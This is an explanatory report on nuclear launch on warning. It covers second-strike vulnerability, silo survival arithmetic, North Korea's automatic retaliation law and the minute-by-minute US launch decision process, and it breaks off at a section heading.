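# Launch on warning when states lose confidence in their second strike

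## What launch on warning is and the fear it answers

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles in retaliation on sensor evidence alone, before any attacking warhead has exploded. These are usually intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos, which an enemy can target in advance because they cannot move. If the missiles are launched in time, the attacking warheads hit empty silos, but the launched missiles cannot be recalled. The idea is nearly as old as the ICBM. According to *Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr, 2001), science adviser Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower in June 1959 that sensors able to detect Soviet missiles on take-off could give the United States time to fire its own before losing them. Specialists still disagree about how far the United States, Russia and China depend on such a plan.

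A state considers launch on warning when it doubts that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence depends on a potential attacker believing that the other side will retaliate. A second strike is retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack, and a state can have a large arsenal without being capable of one. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this argument when most commentators thought that deterrence was assured because both sides had bombs. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958). The journalist Richard Rovere had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a country with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each. Wohlstetter answered that the ten bombs would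 probably never reach their targets. Even if the bombers were dispersed to ten places, in shelters strong enough to survive just outside the lip of a bomb crater, he put the chances of one of them surviving at about one in a million.

A counterforce attack is an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. The logic is older than nuclear weapons. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a lecture on deterrence, uses the example of the American B-17 bombers stationed in the Philippines in 1941. Washington hoped that the prospect of retaliation would restrain Japan. The crews had lined the aircraft up for a quick take-off, which was supposed to make the threat believable. This also made the bombers an attractive target that was easy to hit, and Japan struck them first.

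A counterforce attack usually aims at damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an opponent's nuclear weapons can do. A state can destroy those weapons before launch, intercept them in flight, or protect what they would hit. In the 1960s the US Air Force wanted its Minuteman ICBMs chiefly to destroy some 600 "time-urgent" targets, such as Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, before they could endanger the United States or its allies. Whether damage limitation is worth attempting depends on cost. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, had an Air Force general, Glenn Kent, compare programmes ranging from offensive missiles to fallout shelters. Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense* records the conclusion that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment more cheaply with a larger attack, and American policy shifted towards protecting the country's own second strike.

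That finding concerned the costs of one period, and not every government has drawn the same lesson. Milne's (2017) study of nuclear rivalries describes two long-term courses. States can accept that each side will remain vulnerable to the other and seek only a secure second strike, or they can reject mutual vulnerability and pursue capabilities that promise to make nuclear war more tolerable. If a state takes the second course, its rival has reason to worry about its own ability to retaliate.

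This worry is most dangerous in a crisis, when each side may conclude that it had better go first. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems near. Fairly small technical choices affect it, such as how many warheads each missile carries. A silo-based missile with ten warheads is an attractive target because an attacker might use only two warheads to destroy it. The United States keeps one warhead on each of its ICBMs day to day, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) gives a lower incentive to strike first as the reason. The review also argues that taking those missiles off alert could damage crisis stability by giving an adversary more reason to attack. Critics of fast launch also appeal to crisis stability.

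### Four ways a second strike can fail

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to run affordably and without accidents in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past active defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. Reaching enemy territory was largely a question of fuel, and was a bigger problem for bombers than it is for ICBMs. If we set aside that hurdle and the peacetime one, a second strike can fail at any of the other four.

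The attack may destroy the weapons before they can be launched, as it would have destroyed Rovere's ten bombers. Fear that missiles in silos could be lost the same way drove most of the American debate over launch on warning.

A nuclear force can survive an attack but fail to retaliate because the attack has killed the leaders who can order retaliation, or cut them off from the force. Such an attack is called decapitation. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* states that a country's means of command must still work after any attack the country hopes to deter. Leaders and communications may be easier to reach than the weapons. In its 1981 study *MX Missile Basing*, the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, calculated that missiles from submarines near the American coast could hit Washington within five to ten minutes of launch, while Soviet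 ICBMs needed about half an hour to reach American silos. The study treats the link between the president and the command posts as the hardest part of the system to guarantee.

Defences may intercept the missiles that are launched in retaliation. A defence that could never stop a full attack might cope with the missiles left after a counterforce attack has destroyed most of the force, so interception matters most in combination with such an attack.

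The threat of retaliation may fail to deter an attacker that expects to be hit but judges the damage acceptable. Wohlstetter thought the few of Rovere's bombers that happened to be in the air might do very little harm compared with what Russia had suffered in past wars. A state can't determine what damage an attacker would accept by inspecting hardware, because that depends on what the other government values and how it weighs its losses. The state can therefore still doubt its deterrent even when it expects a good number of its weapons to survive.

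Launch on warning directly addresses the first of these fears. It helps against decapitation only if the order goes out before the attack reaches the people who must give it. It helps against interception and an enemy's tolerance for damage because more missiles are launched. But it makes peacetime operation harder, the first hurdle on Wohlstetter's list, in which he included false alarms and accidents.

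### What a leader knows, and when

A state that expects or suffers a nuclear attack can fire at four points, and its leader has different evidence at each.

| Course | When the state fires | What the leader has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Before the enemy launches | Signs of preparation, such as nuclear forces dispersing or going on alert |
| Launch on warning | After an apparent enemy launch, before any warhead explodes | Reports from satellites and radars |
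| Launch under attack | After the first confirmed explosions, with more warheads still on the way | The same reports, and nuclear explosions on the state's own territory |
| Ride-out | After absorbing the whole attack | The damage itself, and whatever communications still work |

Strategic warning means signs that an enemy is preparing an attack, and tactical warning means evidence that it has launched one. The two can be only minutes apart, which is why Burr places launch on warning "just short of preemption". A leader who pre-empts is guessing at the enemy's intentions, which may still change. Launching after tactical warning relies instead on a guess that the sensors are right, and if they are wrong, the launch is a first strike.

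Sensor evidence of an attack improves as the minutes pass. The Office of Technology Assessment examined what the United States could learn about a Soviet attack if it bought good equipment. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket motors and show almost immediately how many missiles there were, their types and their rough launch points. Several more minutes of observation would show very roughly whether the missiles were heading only for the central United States, where the silos are, or for the coasts as well. About fifteen minutes after launch, radars near the United States would provide much more precise data, showing which groups of silos and which cities were in danger. Russia's system has divided the work in a similar way. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian major general, explains that Russian satellites could show where missiles came from and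 how large the attack was, but only the radars on the country's borders could determine where the warheads were going. He adds that a decision to launch follows only after the radars have reported.

Waiting for the first explosions before firing seems much more cautious than firing on warning alone, since almost nothing in nature resembles a nuclear detonation. Whether it is practical depends on which warheads arrive first. Warheads from submarines could explode on American soil well before the ICBMs reached the silos, and a president could then have physical proof of the attack and still have a few minutes to fire. But if the first warheads to arrive were aimed at the silos, waiting for an explosion would mean losing missiles.

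Even with a good picture of the attack, a leader might not know its purpose. The satellites could not show early on whether the enemy had deliberately spared certain targets, which might be the best clue to what it wanted. But the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a leader who rode out the attack would always know much more soon afterwards, with sensors and communications damaged. Riding out the attack does give the leader more time and certainty that the attack was real.

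In 1958 Robert Fearey, a State Department official, had already distinguished similar possibilities when considering how far the president could consult the British prime minister before retaliating. Fearey saw no chance of consultation once bombs were falling. If sensors detected an incoming attack, he thought "there might be time" to discuss whether the warning was accurate. He expected proper consultation only if the Soviet Union began with a non-nuclear attack or Western intelligence learned of a nuclear attack in advance.

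### Two meanings of "launch under attack"

The table's terms differ from official American usage. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, points out that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined launch on warning and launch under attack identically during the Cold War. Their dictionary placed launch under attack "subsequent to tactical warning" and "prior to first impact", so a president could order it before any warhead exploded. The Office of Technology Assessment used the phrase the same way, as does the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who describes it as an option to fire ICBMs once Russian missiles have taken off.

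Others distinguish launch under attack from launch on warning. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of fast launch, reported that top commanders with advance authority to launch under stated conditions had to wait until an attack was confirmed. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, called this delayed response "launch under attack". Burr applies the phrase to a 1960 paper by government planners who doubted that the United States should ever fire missiles on the basis of a warning system alone and wanted a reliable bomb alarm to report actual hits. Dvorkin's scheme includes only first strikes, launch-on-warning strikes and retaliatory strikes, with no separate category for firing after the first explosions.

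From here on, this report uses the definitions in the table. Launch on warning means firing before any attacking warhead has exploded. Launch under attack means firing after the first confirmed explosions, except where a source plainly uses the term in the American official sense, which usually doesn't include a commitment to wait for an explosion.

The terms themselves are disputed. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, the critics Montoya and Kemp argued that "launch on warning" better describes what the United States calls launch under attack. Defenders of the American posture answered in War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*. They cited a State Department fact sheet according to which the country has no launch-on-warning doctrine, and noted that people use the two terms interchangeably. Agreeing on definitions would not have ended the argument, because a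 state can have the ability and plans to launch on warning without having a doctrine of doing so.

### Capability, option and reliance

A launch-on-warning capability consists of sensors that detect the attack in time, communications that transmit the order, and missiles and trained crews that can carry it out within minutes. An option is a prepared entry in the war plan, with targets assigned, that a leader can select. Reliance is a policy of counting on early launch because the force would probably not survive otherwise.

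For a time, the United States had a launch-under-attack option, in the official sense, that it might not have been able to carry out. The option was in the American war plan from October 1979, but in mid-1981 a Defense Department study rated the probability that the command and communications systems could assure its execution as "extremely low."

Relying on early launch matters most to the person who must decide whether to fire. The Office of Technology Assessment examined it as one way of basing the MX, a new ICBM. The missiles would sit in existing silos, where Soviet warheads could destroy them, and the United States would plan to launch them before the warheads arrived. That would have meant relying on launch under attack "as opposed merely to preserving it as a possibility", which the United States already did. The supporting equipment would have cost billions of dollars, against tens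 of billions for other ways of protecting the missiles. But a president who relies on early launch and declines to fire may lose the missiles. A president who merely has the capability can wait to find out whether the warning was real and still be able to retaliate with submarines and whatever else survives.

American governments have repeatedly claimed this second position. President Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear targeting called for pre-planned options to launch vulnerable ICBMs on warning, but denied that launch on warning was US policy. President Reagan's 1981 directive ruled out relying on it in an "irrevocable manner" but also sought to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what the United States would do. In 2022, the U.S. Department of Defense wrote that the country keeps the capability to launch during a nuclear attack, does not rely on it, and arranges its forces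 to withstand an initial attack. The department also rejected the label "hair trigger", which critics use for forces and procedures kept ready for a launch decision within minutes. A new nuclear strategy review was still pending in August 2026, when the Arms Control Association published *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

Statements like these are weak evidence by themselves, because a government may keep its intentions vague to leave its enemy uncertain, or deny relying on early launch to avoid criticism at home. The systems a state has built are often more informative. Dvorkin notes that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever declared that it would depend mostly on retaliation after an attack, but he interprets their investment in mobile missiles and submarines as preparation for a guaranteed second strike. Much of the dispute about particular countries comes from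 treating proof that a state can launch on warning, or has the option to, as proof that it relies on doing so.

A state may also come to rely on launch on warning without choosing to. In 1970 Paul Nitze, then negotiating arms limits with the Soviet Union, called it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. But he conceded that Washington could "be forced" into it if its Minuteman missiles came to seem even theoretically vulnerable. On that view, doubt about whether its missiles would survive can push a state into launch on warning before anyone has built the weapons that would justify the doubt. The doubt may come from more accurate missiles or, in future, from a rival's lead in artificial intelligence. James Winnefeld, a retired American admiral writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019), described how the resulting time pressure might lead a president to fail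 to answer a real attack or to answer a false warning. When does fear for the second strike push a state into launch on warning, and how much does that add to the risk of an unintended nuclear war?

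## How early launch restores a threatened retaliation

Simple arithmetic explains much of the appeal of launch on warning. Suppose a state has N missiles in silos, an attacker aims n warheads at each silo, and each warhead has a probability k of destroying its target. A missile survives only if every warhead aimed at it fails, so if failures are independent, the expected number of survivors is N(1 − k)^n.

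A hypothetical state has 300 missiles, each carrying one warhead. An attacker aims two warheads at every silo, and each has an 80% chance of destroying it. The chance of a silo surviving both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, which leaves 12 missiles. If the attacker also has a missile defence that can stop 40 missiles, it can stop all 12, so none get through in retaliation. But if the state fires all 300 before the attacker's warheads arrive, the defence stops 40 and 260 get through.

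The number of survivors depends heavily on k. The physicist David Hafemeister, in *Science and society test VIII*, gave a way to estimate it:

k = R(1 − e^(−a)), where a = Y^(2/3) / (0.22 × H^(2/3) × CEP^2)

R is the chance that the attacking missile works, Y is the warhead's yield in megatons, and H is the pressure the silo can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). CEP, the circular error probable, is the radius in nautical miles within which half the warheads land. For the Soviet SS-18, a heavy ICBM with ten warheads, Hafemeister assumed a yield of 0.75 megatons and a CEP of 0.15 nautical miles. A working warhead would destroy an American silo built to withstand 2,000 psi 65% of the time, or 52% once he allowed for one missile in five failing. With two warheads per silo, about 230 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive. With three, about 100 would survive, but the attack would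 use up nearly the whole SS-18 force.

Accuracy matters more than hardening. In Hafemeister's calculation, a 10% smaller CEP raised the kill probability by about 11%, while a 10% harder silo lowered it by only about 4%. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, gave the example of hardening a silo from 300 to 2,000 psi, which would probably defeat a missile of moderate accuracy and yield. Against Hafemeister's SS-18, the same hardening would only reduce a working warhead's chance of destroying the silo from about 98% to 65%, and the attacker could cancel that gain by roughly halving the CEP.

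No attacker could be sure of these figures. The explosion of one warhead can destroy the next one to arrive, an effect called fratricide, and for this reason Hafemeister doubted that anyone would aim more than two at a silo. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests rules out a rehearsal. Neither superpower had fired missiles over the North Pole, where small errors in mapping the Earth's gravity could shift every warhead in the same direction. Such an error would violate the formula's assumption that failures are independent. In the invented example, if k were 60% instead of 80%, 48 missiles would survive and eight would get past the defence. An attacker therefore runs some risk even against a state that rides out the attack, but much less than against one that launches on warning.

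### The attacker's gamble

Early launch may fail because the sensors miss the attack, the leader hesitates, or the order doesn't reach the crews in time. If the attacker puts the chance of a successful early launch at 50%, it should expect 130 missiles to arrive on average. At 10%, the average is 26. These averages are a little misleading, because in the example either 260 missiles arrive or none do. At 10%, the attacker would probably escape retaliation altogether, but few political aims would be worth a one-in-ten chance of being hit by 260 nuclear missiles.

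The argument that early launch deters rests on the attacker's uncertainty about whether the victim will launch. A government has to commit to a disarming strike, a first strike intended to leave the victim unable to retaliate effectively, before it can find out what the victim's leader will do, and the leader may not know either. Even if a president privately resolved never to fire on sensor evidence alone, the attacker would still have to plan for a launch as long as it could see the satellites, radars and ready missiles that made one possible. Reagan's 1981 directive sought to create this kind of doubt in Moscow.

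In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (1987), the physicist Richard Garwin said that any rational Soviet planner would have to assume that an attack might destroy the Minuteman silos but not the missiles. Garwin did not want the United States to rely on launch under attack, in the official American sense of the term. He valued it as a "last ditch capability" in case the submarines suddenly became vulnerable or Soviet missiles proved more accurate than expected. A state in that position would be better off if it could launch its missiles quickly instead of having them locked up for an hour after the order.

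In a crisis, though, the attacker may fear that the other side will fire all 300 missiles at it if it waits. If it considers only how many missiles will arrive, attacking is better whenever the chance of being attacked is higher than the chance that early launch works. An early launch with a 50% chance of working therefore deters the attacker until it puts the risk of being hit above 50%. If the chance is only 10%, early launch stops deterring once the attacker puts that risk above 10%, which it might well do in a bad crisis. A doubtful launch-on-warning capability thus deters best in quiet times, when a disarming strike is least likely anyway.

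If both sides can launch early, each has less reason to fear waiting. Garwin hoped that the Soviet Union could do this too, because otherwise Soviet leaders might conclude that they had to strike first. But he thought the worst case would be if both sides had accurate missiles and no other means of retaliation. Each would then stand ready to fire at the first sign of the other's launch, which he called "a hair trigger situation". If only one side had accurate missiles, that side would have no reason to hurry.

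A state that wants an attacker to worry about an early launch needs the full capability to carry one out, even if it never intends to. The same equipment makes it possible to launch on a false alarm, so the state has to weigh the expected harm from such a launch against any deterrence it gains.

### What early launch cannot fix

Early launch does not fully protect even missiles in silos, because some attacking warheads may arrive early. Dust, wind and other effects of their explosions can prevent missiles from leaving silos that are still intact. Specialists call this pin-down. An attacker could use a few warheads to pin the missiles down and the rest to destroy the silos.

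The value of the extra missiles depends on what limits the defence. The defence in the example can stop at most 40 missiles, so 300 would overwhelm it but 12 would not. A defence that stopped 90% of arriving missiles would let through about 30 of the 300, or about one of the 12. If a defence could stop all 300, launching early would make no difference. Garwin described this dilemma in discussing the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's 1983 programme for a large missile defence. If such a defence worked, Soviet leaders facing an American first strike could fire at once and lose their missiles to the defence, or wait and lose them in their silos.

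Decapitation is a more serious problem, since the order has to go out within minutes. Leitenberg observed that an attack on command facilities could be much smaller than one on the missiles and still undercut a state's ability to use its whole force. An electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, can disrupt communications by damaging electronics over a wide area. Hafemeister estimated that an explosion about 500 kilometres up would expose the whole United States to it. He thought that fear of losing control could itself tempt a state to adopt launch on warning, although both superpowers had partly protected their systems and also had submarines. The Office of Technology Assessment judged it extremely difficult to build a command system that would survive every contingency.

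Early launch does not deter an attacker that can absorb the damage or repair it quickly. If an attacker would accept being hit by 50 warheads but not 200, raising the number that arrive from none to 260 restores deterrence. But if good shelters, dispersed industry or fast reconstruction would let it accept 260, the state has no more missiles to add. The state also could not easily use its missiles to disarm the attacker. Garwin argued that it would not know which of the attacker's silos were already empty, and that the attacker would surely have prepared its remaining missiles for early launch. The retaliation would have to fall largely on other targets, and its deterrent value would depend on how much the attacker cared about them.

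### Other ways to save a second strike

The table applies other remedies to the same invented case. The attacker always has 600 warheads, each with an 80% chance of destroying an ordinary silo, and a defence that can stop 40 missiles. The sizes of the remedies are also invented, and the entries on cost and risk are rough judgements.

| Measure | Missiles that arrive | Cost and speed | Accident risk |
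|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | 260 if it works, otherwise none | Cheap beside new basing; quick if good sensors exist | High: a false alarm can lead to a launch |
| 300 more missiles in new silos | 80 | Expensive; years of construction | Little added |
| Harder silos, so that k falls to 50% | 35 | Costly; years of construction | Little added |
| Half the missiles moved to mobile launchers that the attacker cannot find | 110 | Expensive; years | Some: warheads travel, and crews may lose contact |
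| 100 of the missiles moved to submarines at sea | About 60 | Very expensive and slow | Low pressure to fire, but contact is harder |
| 900 empty silos added as decoys | 140 | Expensive; years | Little added |
| Predelegation | None by itself | Almost free; immediate | High: more people can launch |
| Automatic retaliation | None by itself | Cheap as a prepared order, harder as a machine | High: a mistaken trigger may go unchecked |

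An attacker can respond to most of these measures. New silos help at first because the attacker has only one warhead for each of the 600 missiles. If it builds another 600 warheads, the survivors fall to 24 and the defence stops them all. With ten warheads on each missile, the attacker needs only 60 new missiles to offset 300 new missiles and their silos. Better accuracy offsets hardening, as Hafemeister's formula shows.

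Decoys are more promising in theory because the attacker has to hit the empty silos too. In the late 1970s the United States planned to hide MX missiles among empty shelters. Robert Soule and Davison, of the Congressional Budget Office, studied a version with vertical shelters, while the administration was considering one in which missiles would move along rails in covered trenches. According to figures in Garwin's interview, the plan called for 4,600 shelters and 2,000 warheads. At ten warheads per missile that makes 200 missiles, so the Soviet Union would have had to attack 23 shelters to be sure of hitting one missile. The scheme works only if the attacker doesn't know which shelters are full, since it could otherwise ignore the empty ones.

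Submarines also depend on concealment, but the ocean provides far more of it. The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter on *Small Submarine Basing of MX* attributes their high survivability to the ocean's vastness. This protects them only while they are at sea. Garwin recalled that the United States had long kept perhaps 600 submarine warheads in a single port, where two Soviet warheads could have destroyed them all. Mobile launchers on land have less room to hide and may lose contact with their commanders when they disperse to remote areas.

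Measures that help weapons survive an attack also give leaders time to check a warning. The Harvard economist Thomas Schelling regarded a survivable force as insurance against pre-emptive war and war by false alarm, as well as against deliberate attack. Launch on warning saves money but reduces the time to check a warning. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, among the options for basing the MX missile, communications and command equipment was a major part of the cost only for launch under attack.

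Predelegation gives subordinates advance authority to launch under stated conditions. It doesn't change the number of surviving weapons in the example, which stays at 12, but it makes it more likely that someone can use them after a decapitation strike. Combined with early launch, it could save the whole force if the attack killed the leader first. But subordinates may know less about what is happening, and in a false alarm they might have nobody above them to stop the launch. Automatic retaliation goes further by fixing the response in advance.

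### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea has written such a response into law. On 8 September 2022, its Supreme People's Assembly adopted a law on nuclear forces that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the weapons. Under the law, if an enemy attack endangers his command and control, North Korea's forces must carry out a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance (Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*).

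The clause covers danger from non-nuclear weapons, and it can apply before the command system is destroyed. Ellen Kim of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in the center's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* that the law's other conditions for nuclear use include a nuclear or non-nuclear strike on the leadership that has happened or is imminent. North Korea could therefore use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional missile attack on Kim Jong Un's headquarters, or because it believed such an attack was coming.

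South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan and a related plan for "massive punishment and retaliation" involve conventional precision strikes on North Korean missile launchers and leadership. Davenport interpreted the automatic clause as a way to deter such a decapitation strike by showing that it would not neutralise the nuclear force. Launch on warning follows the same logic, since in both cases the attacker must assume that destroying the target, whether the missiles or the leader, would come too late to prevent retaliation.

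It is less clear how the strike would work. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), from the North Korea analysis website 38 North, compared several ways Kim could arrange a launch if he were dead or cut off. Naming a successor would keep a political leader in charge, but the successor might become a rival or might choose not to retaliate in order to save himself. Predelegation to the military would make the forces readier, but it would also make accidental launches more likely and require Kim to trust generals, whom he has often replaced. The paper judged that the law best fitted an "automatic" model. Kim would prepare an order for use if he feared that an attack was about to remove him, and commanders would then fire available weapons from assigned sites at assigned targets.

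The law provides for a command organisation to assist Kim from decision to execution, which 38 North's analysts took as evidence that people would still be involved in carrying out such an order. In *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, written for the Asia Pacific Leadership Network, Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses thought it excessive to read the clause as predelegation. Lee thought it more closely resembled Perimeter, the Soviet system for sending launch orders after an attack on the leadership, and expected North Korea to try to build a comparable system in the long term. The law is good evidence of what North Korea wants its enemies to believe, but it is much weaker evidence that any system for carrying out the order exists.

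A revised constitution has since added to the dispute. Under it, Kim "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation, as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). The institute regards this as North Korea's first mention of delegation and a possible move towards decentralised command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) finds it highly probable that the text only makes public what North Korea already planned, and traces delegated authority to the 2022 law. The earlier 38 North analysts had found nothing in that law to suggest passing launch authority to a successor. Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026) reported that the South Korean government released the new text in May 2026 and that North Korea put it online in November. Some press coverage,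 including IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?*, presented the automatic strike as a new rule but quoted wording from the 2022 law.

An automatic strike could be launched by mistake. Someone has to judge that the command system is in danger, possibly during a conventional war in which communications fail for ordinary reasons. The Asia Pacific Leadership Network's other commentary, *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, argues that the clause greatly increases the risk of nuclear use by accident or miscalculation. If Kim doubts that the prepared order would get through, he might also feel pressure to use his weapons before losing them, a risk that 38 North's analysts considered inherent in the automatic model.

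### Why states with many fixed missiles choose it

Early launch most benefits a state with a large force in silos. When it works, it saves N − N(1 − k)^n missiles, or 288 in the example. A state with 20 silos under the same attack would save about 19. Both states need satellites, radars and secure communications, and much of the cost is the same whether they protect 20 missiles or 300. A state that keeps most of its warheads on submarines at sea gains even less, because most of its force would survive anyway.

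A state can save money by putting several warheads on each missile, but doing so gives it more reason to launch early. If the state in the example had put its 300 warheads on 30 missiles, the attacker could destroy nearly all of them with 60 warheads instead of 600. Garwin called this "self-induced vulnerability".

Launch on warning can also be faster and cheaper to adopt than a more survivable force. Submarines, mobile launchers and large fields of decoys take years to build, and a rival may improve its accuracy or defences before they are ready. A state that already has adequate sensors can adopt launch on warning by changing its procedures and training its crews, without moving its missiles. A government may intend this as a stopgap, then find the safer alternatives hard to justify to a finance ministry because the missiles already appear protected.

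Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, puts the country's arsenal at roughly 60 to 100 weapons, and Kim has favoured mobile launchers over large fields of silos. Lee describes North Korea's early-warning system as weak, and a state that can't reliably detect incoming missiles can't launch on warning. North Korea's law instead provides for pre-emption and for a strike triggered by an attack on its command.

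## From detected launch to missiles away

A state that detects an attack must still launch its own missiles before the warheads arrive. An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the silos of the central United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) sets out minute by minute how American officials would use that time. The schedule is a former launch officer's reconstruction, not an official document, but a Senate report and several declassified studies describe many of the same steps.

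### The sequence

About a minute after launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors, which burn for four to seven minutes. The warning system compares the signal with those of earlier launches. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that this first signal can be doubtful because other events in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar in infrared. If operators made the sensors less sensitive, they might miss a real launch.

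Officers then have to judge whether the alarm is real. By the fourth minute, two warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. One team works at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and the other at US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. In 1980 the procedure allowed for three conferences. Duty officers at four command posts held the first. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, the second brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president joined only the third, which nobody had convened as of October 1980.

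In Blair's schedule, officers contact the president between the fourth and ninth minutes if confidence is medium or high. They may first need the defense secretary's approval, but can go directly to the president if the secretary is unavailable. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists the secretary, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of Strategic Command among those who would join the conference. Blair writes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The head of Strategic Command has about a minute to describe the threat, the retaliation options and the likely civilian deaths in Russia, and to recommend a response.

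The time it takes to reach the president is the hardest delay to predict. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a president may be travelling abroad or shaking hands in a crowd. *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study by the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas for the US arms control agency, warned that after a surprise attack it could take hours just to assemble the leadership and establish who was in charge.

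Between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight. This completes dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. The satellites detect heat and the radars track a solid object, so whatever causes a false alarm in one should not cause one in the other. In Blair's schedule, the president hears the options just before the radar data arrives and must absorb the new information while deciding.

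The president has until about the seventeenth minute to decide, and no one else can give the order. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, described his own role as giving advice. A Pentagon operations centre checks the president's identity with a code and sends a launch order to the missile, submarine and bomber crews by about the twentieth minute. If an attack has disabled that centre, Blair expects Strategic Command's headquarters near Omaha to send the order. The order is only half as long as a tweet, but the network behind it is large. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, counted more than 100 separate nuclear command and communications systems in the Air Force alone.

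The ICBM crews check that the order is genuine and unlock the missiles, which begin to leave their silos at about minute 22. Launching them all takes five minutes. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30, so the last American missile may be leaving its silo just as they arrive.

### The minutes left for a decision

The time a leader has to judge the alarm and decide is the attacking missile's flight time, minus the time from its launch to a usable warning, minus the time from the decision until the leader's own missiles are safely away.

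Estimates of the time needed to launch missiles after a presidential decision vary a good deal. Builder, Kephart and Laupa (1975), in *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a RAND study for the Air Force, estimated that with modified procedures Minuteman missiles could reach a safe altitude about seven minutes after the decision. The crews of 1975 may have been slower. McDonnell Douglas had allowed 15 minutes before the missiles left the ground, with four to prepare and send the order and 11 for the crews to act on it. According to the RAND study, the Air Force had set the 11-minute interval so that no crew would try to launch before the slowest was ready. Blair, who served on a Minuteman crew in the early 1970s, told the National Security Archive that the crews needed three minutes at most, and that 11 may have been the standard of the late 1960s.

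The table assumes that a satellite warning reaches the command posts after two minutes, as McDonnell Douglas expected, and that radar confirmation comes after 15 minutes.

| Attack and warning | Flight time | Usable warning after | From decision to safety | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs; leader acts on satellite warning | 30 | 2 | 7 | 21 |
| ICBMs; leader waits for radar | 30 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
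| ICBMs; leader waits for radar, slower 1971 procedures | 30 | 15 | 15 or more | None |
| SLBMs fired at the silos from nearby; satellite warning | 10 to 15 | 2 | 7 | 1 to 6 |

The second and third rows also describe the United States before it had warning satellites. Its first long-range warning radars, built in the early 1960s, could give at most 15 minutes' notice. In 1961 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, assured a senator that this was enough time to assess the warning, confer with the president, send the order and launch the alert bombers and some of the Atlas ICBMs. Burr doubts that this was feasible, because the liquid-fuelled missiles of the time could take up to 15 minutes to prepare. The solid-fuelled Minuteman, which could launch in seconds, made McNamara's claim more plausible.

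The leader gets only some of the remaining minutes. In the first row, assessment and the conference would take from the second minute to the tenth, leaving 13 of the 21. Blair gives the president only seven, because Blair allows ten minutes from the decision to the last launch, where RAND estimated seven, and assumes that warheads could start landing after 27 minutes. Burr gives President Carter three to seven minutes in a comparable case.

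If submarines fired at the silos, the normal procedure would probably fail. Even with a 15-minute flight, the president would have to decide by the eighth minute, but in Blair's schedule the briefing on options starts at the ninth. Builder and colleagues likewise found that Minuteman could escape an ICBM attack but not an SLBM attack. They added that Soviet submarine missiles were not accurate enough to destroy silos and would not be in the foreseeable future. Submarines were instead a danger to the people and equipment needed for a launch.

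With so few minutes available, much of the decision has to be made beforehand. Builder and colleagues thought a credible procedure needed agreed criteria for how large an attack would justify a launch and how much confirmation to require. For example, a president might want several independent reports of explosions on American soil before firing. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes but objected to a policy that required it. In its defense act for 2019, Congress called for a study of ways to give the president more time, and Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried it out in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

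The deadline applies only to weapons that the attack would destroy. The Congressional Research Service notes that a president who could count on submarines and airborne bombers might wait. Shanahan similarly distinguishes launch on warning, which may leave only minutes to decide, from other nuclear decisions that could take days or weeks.

### Why the position of the sensors matters

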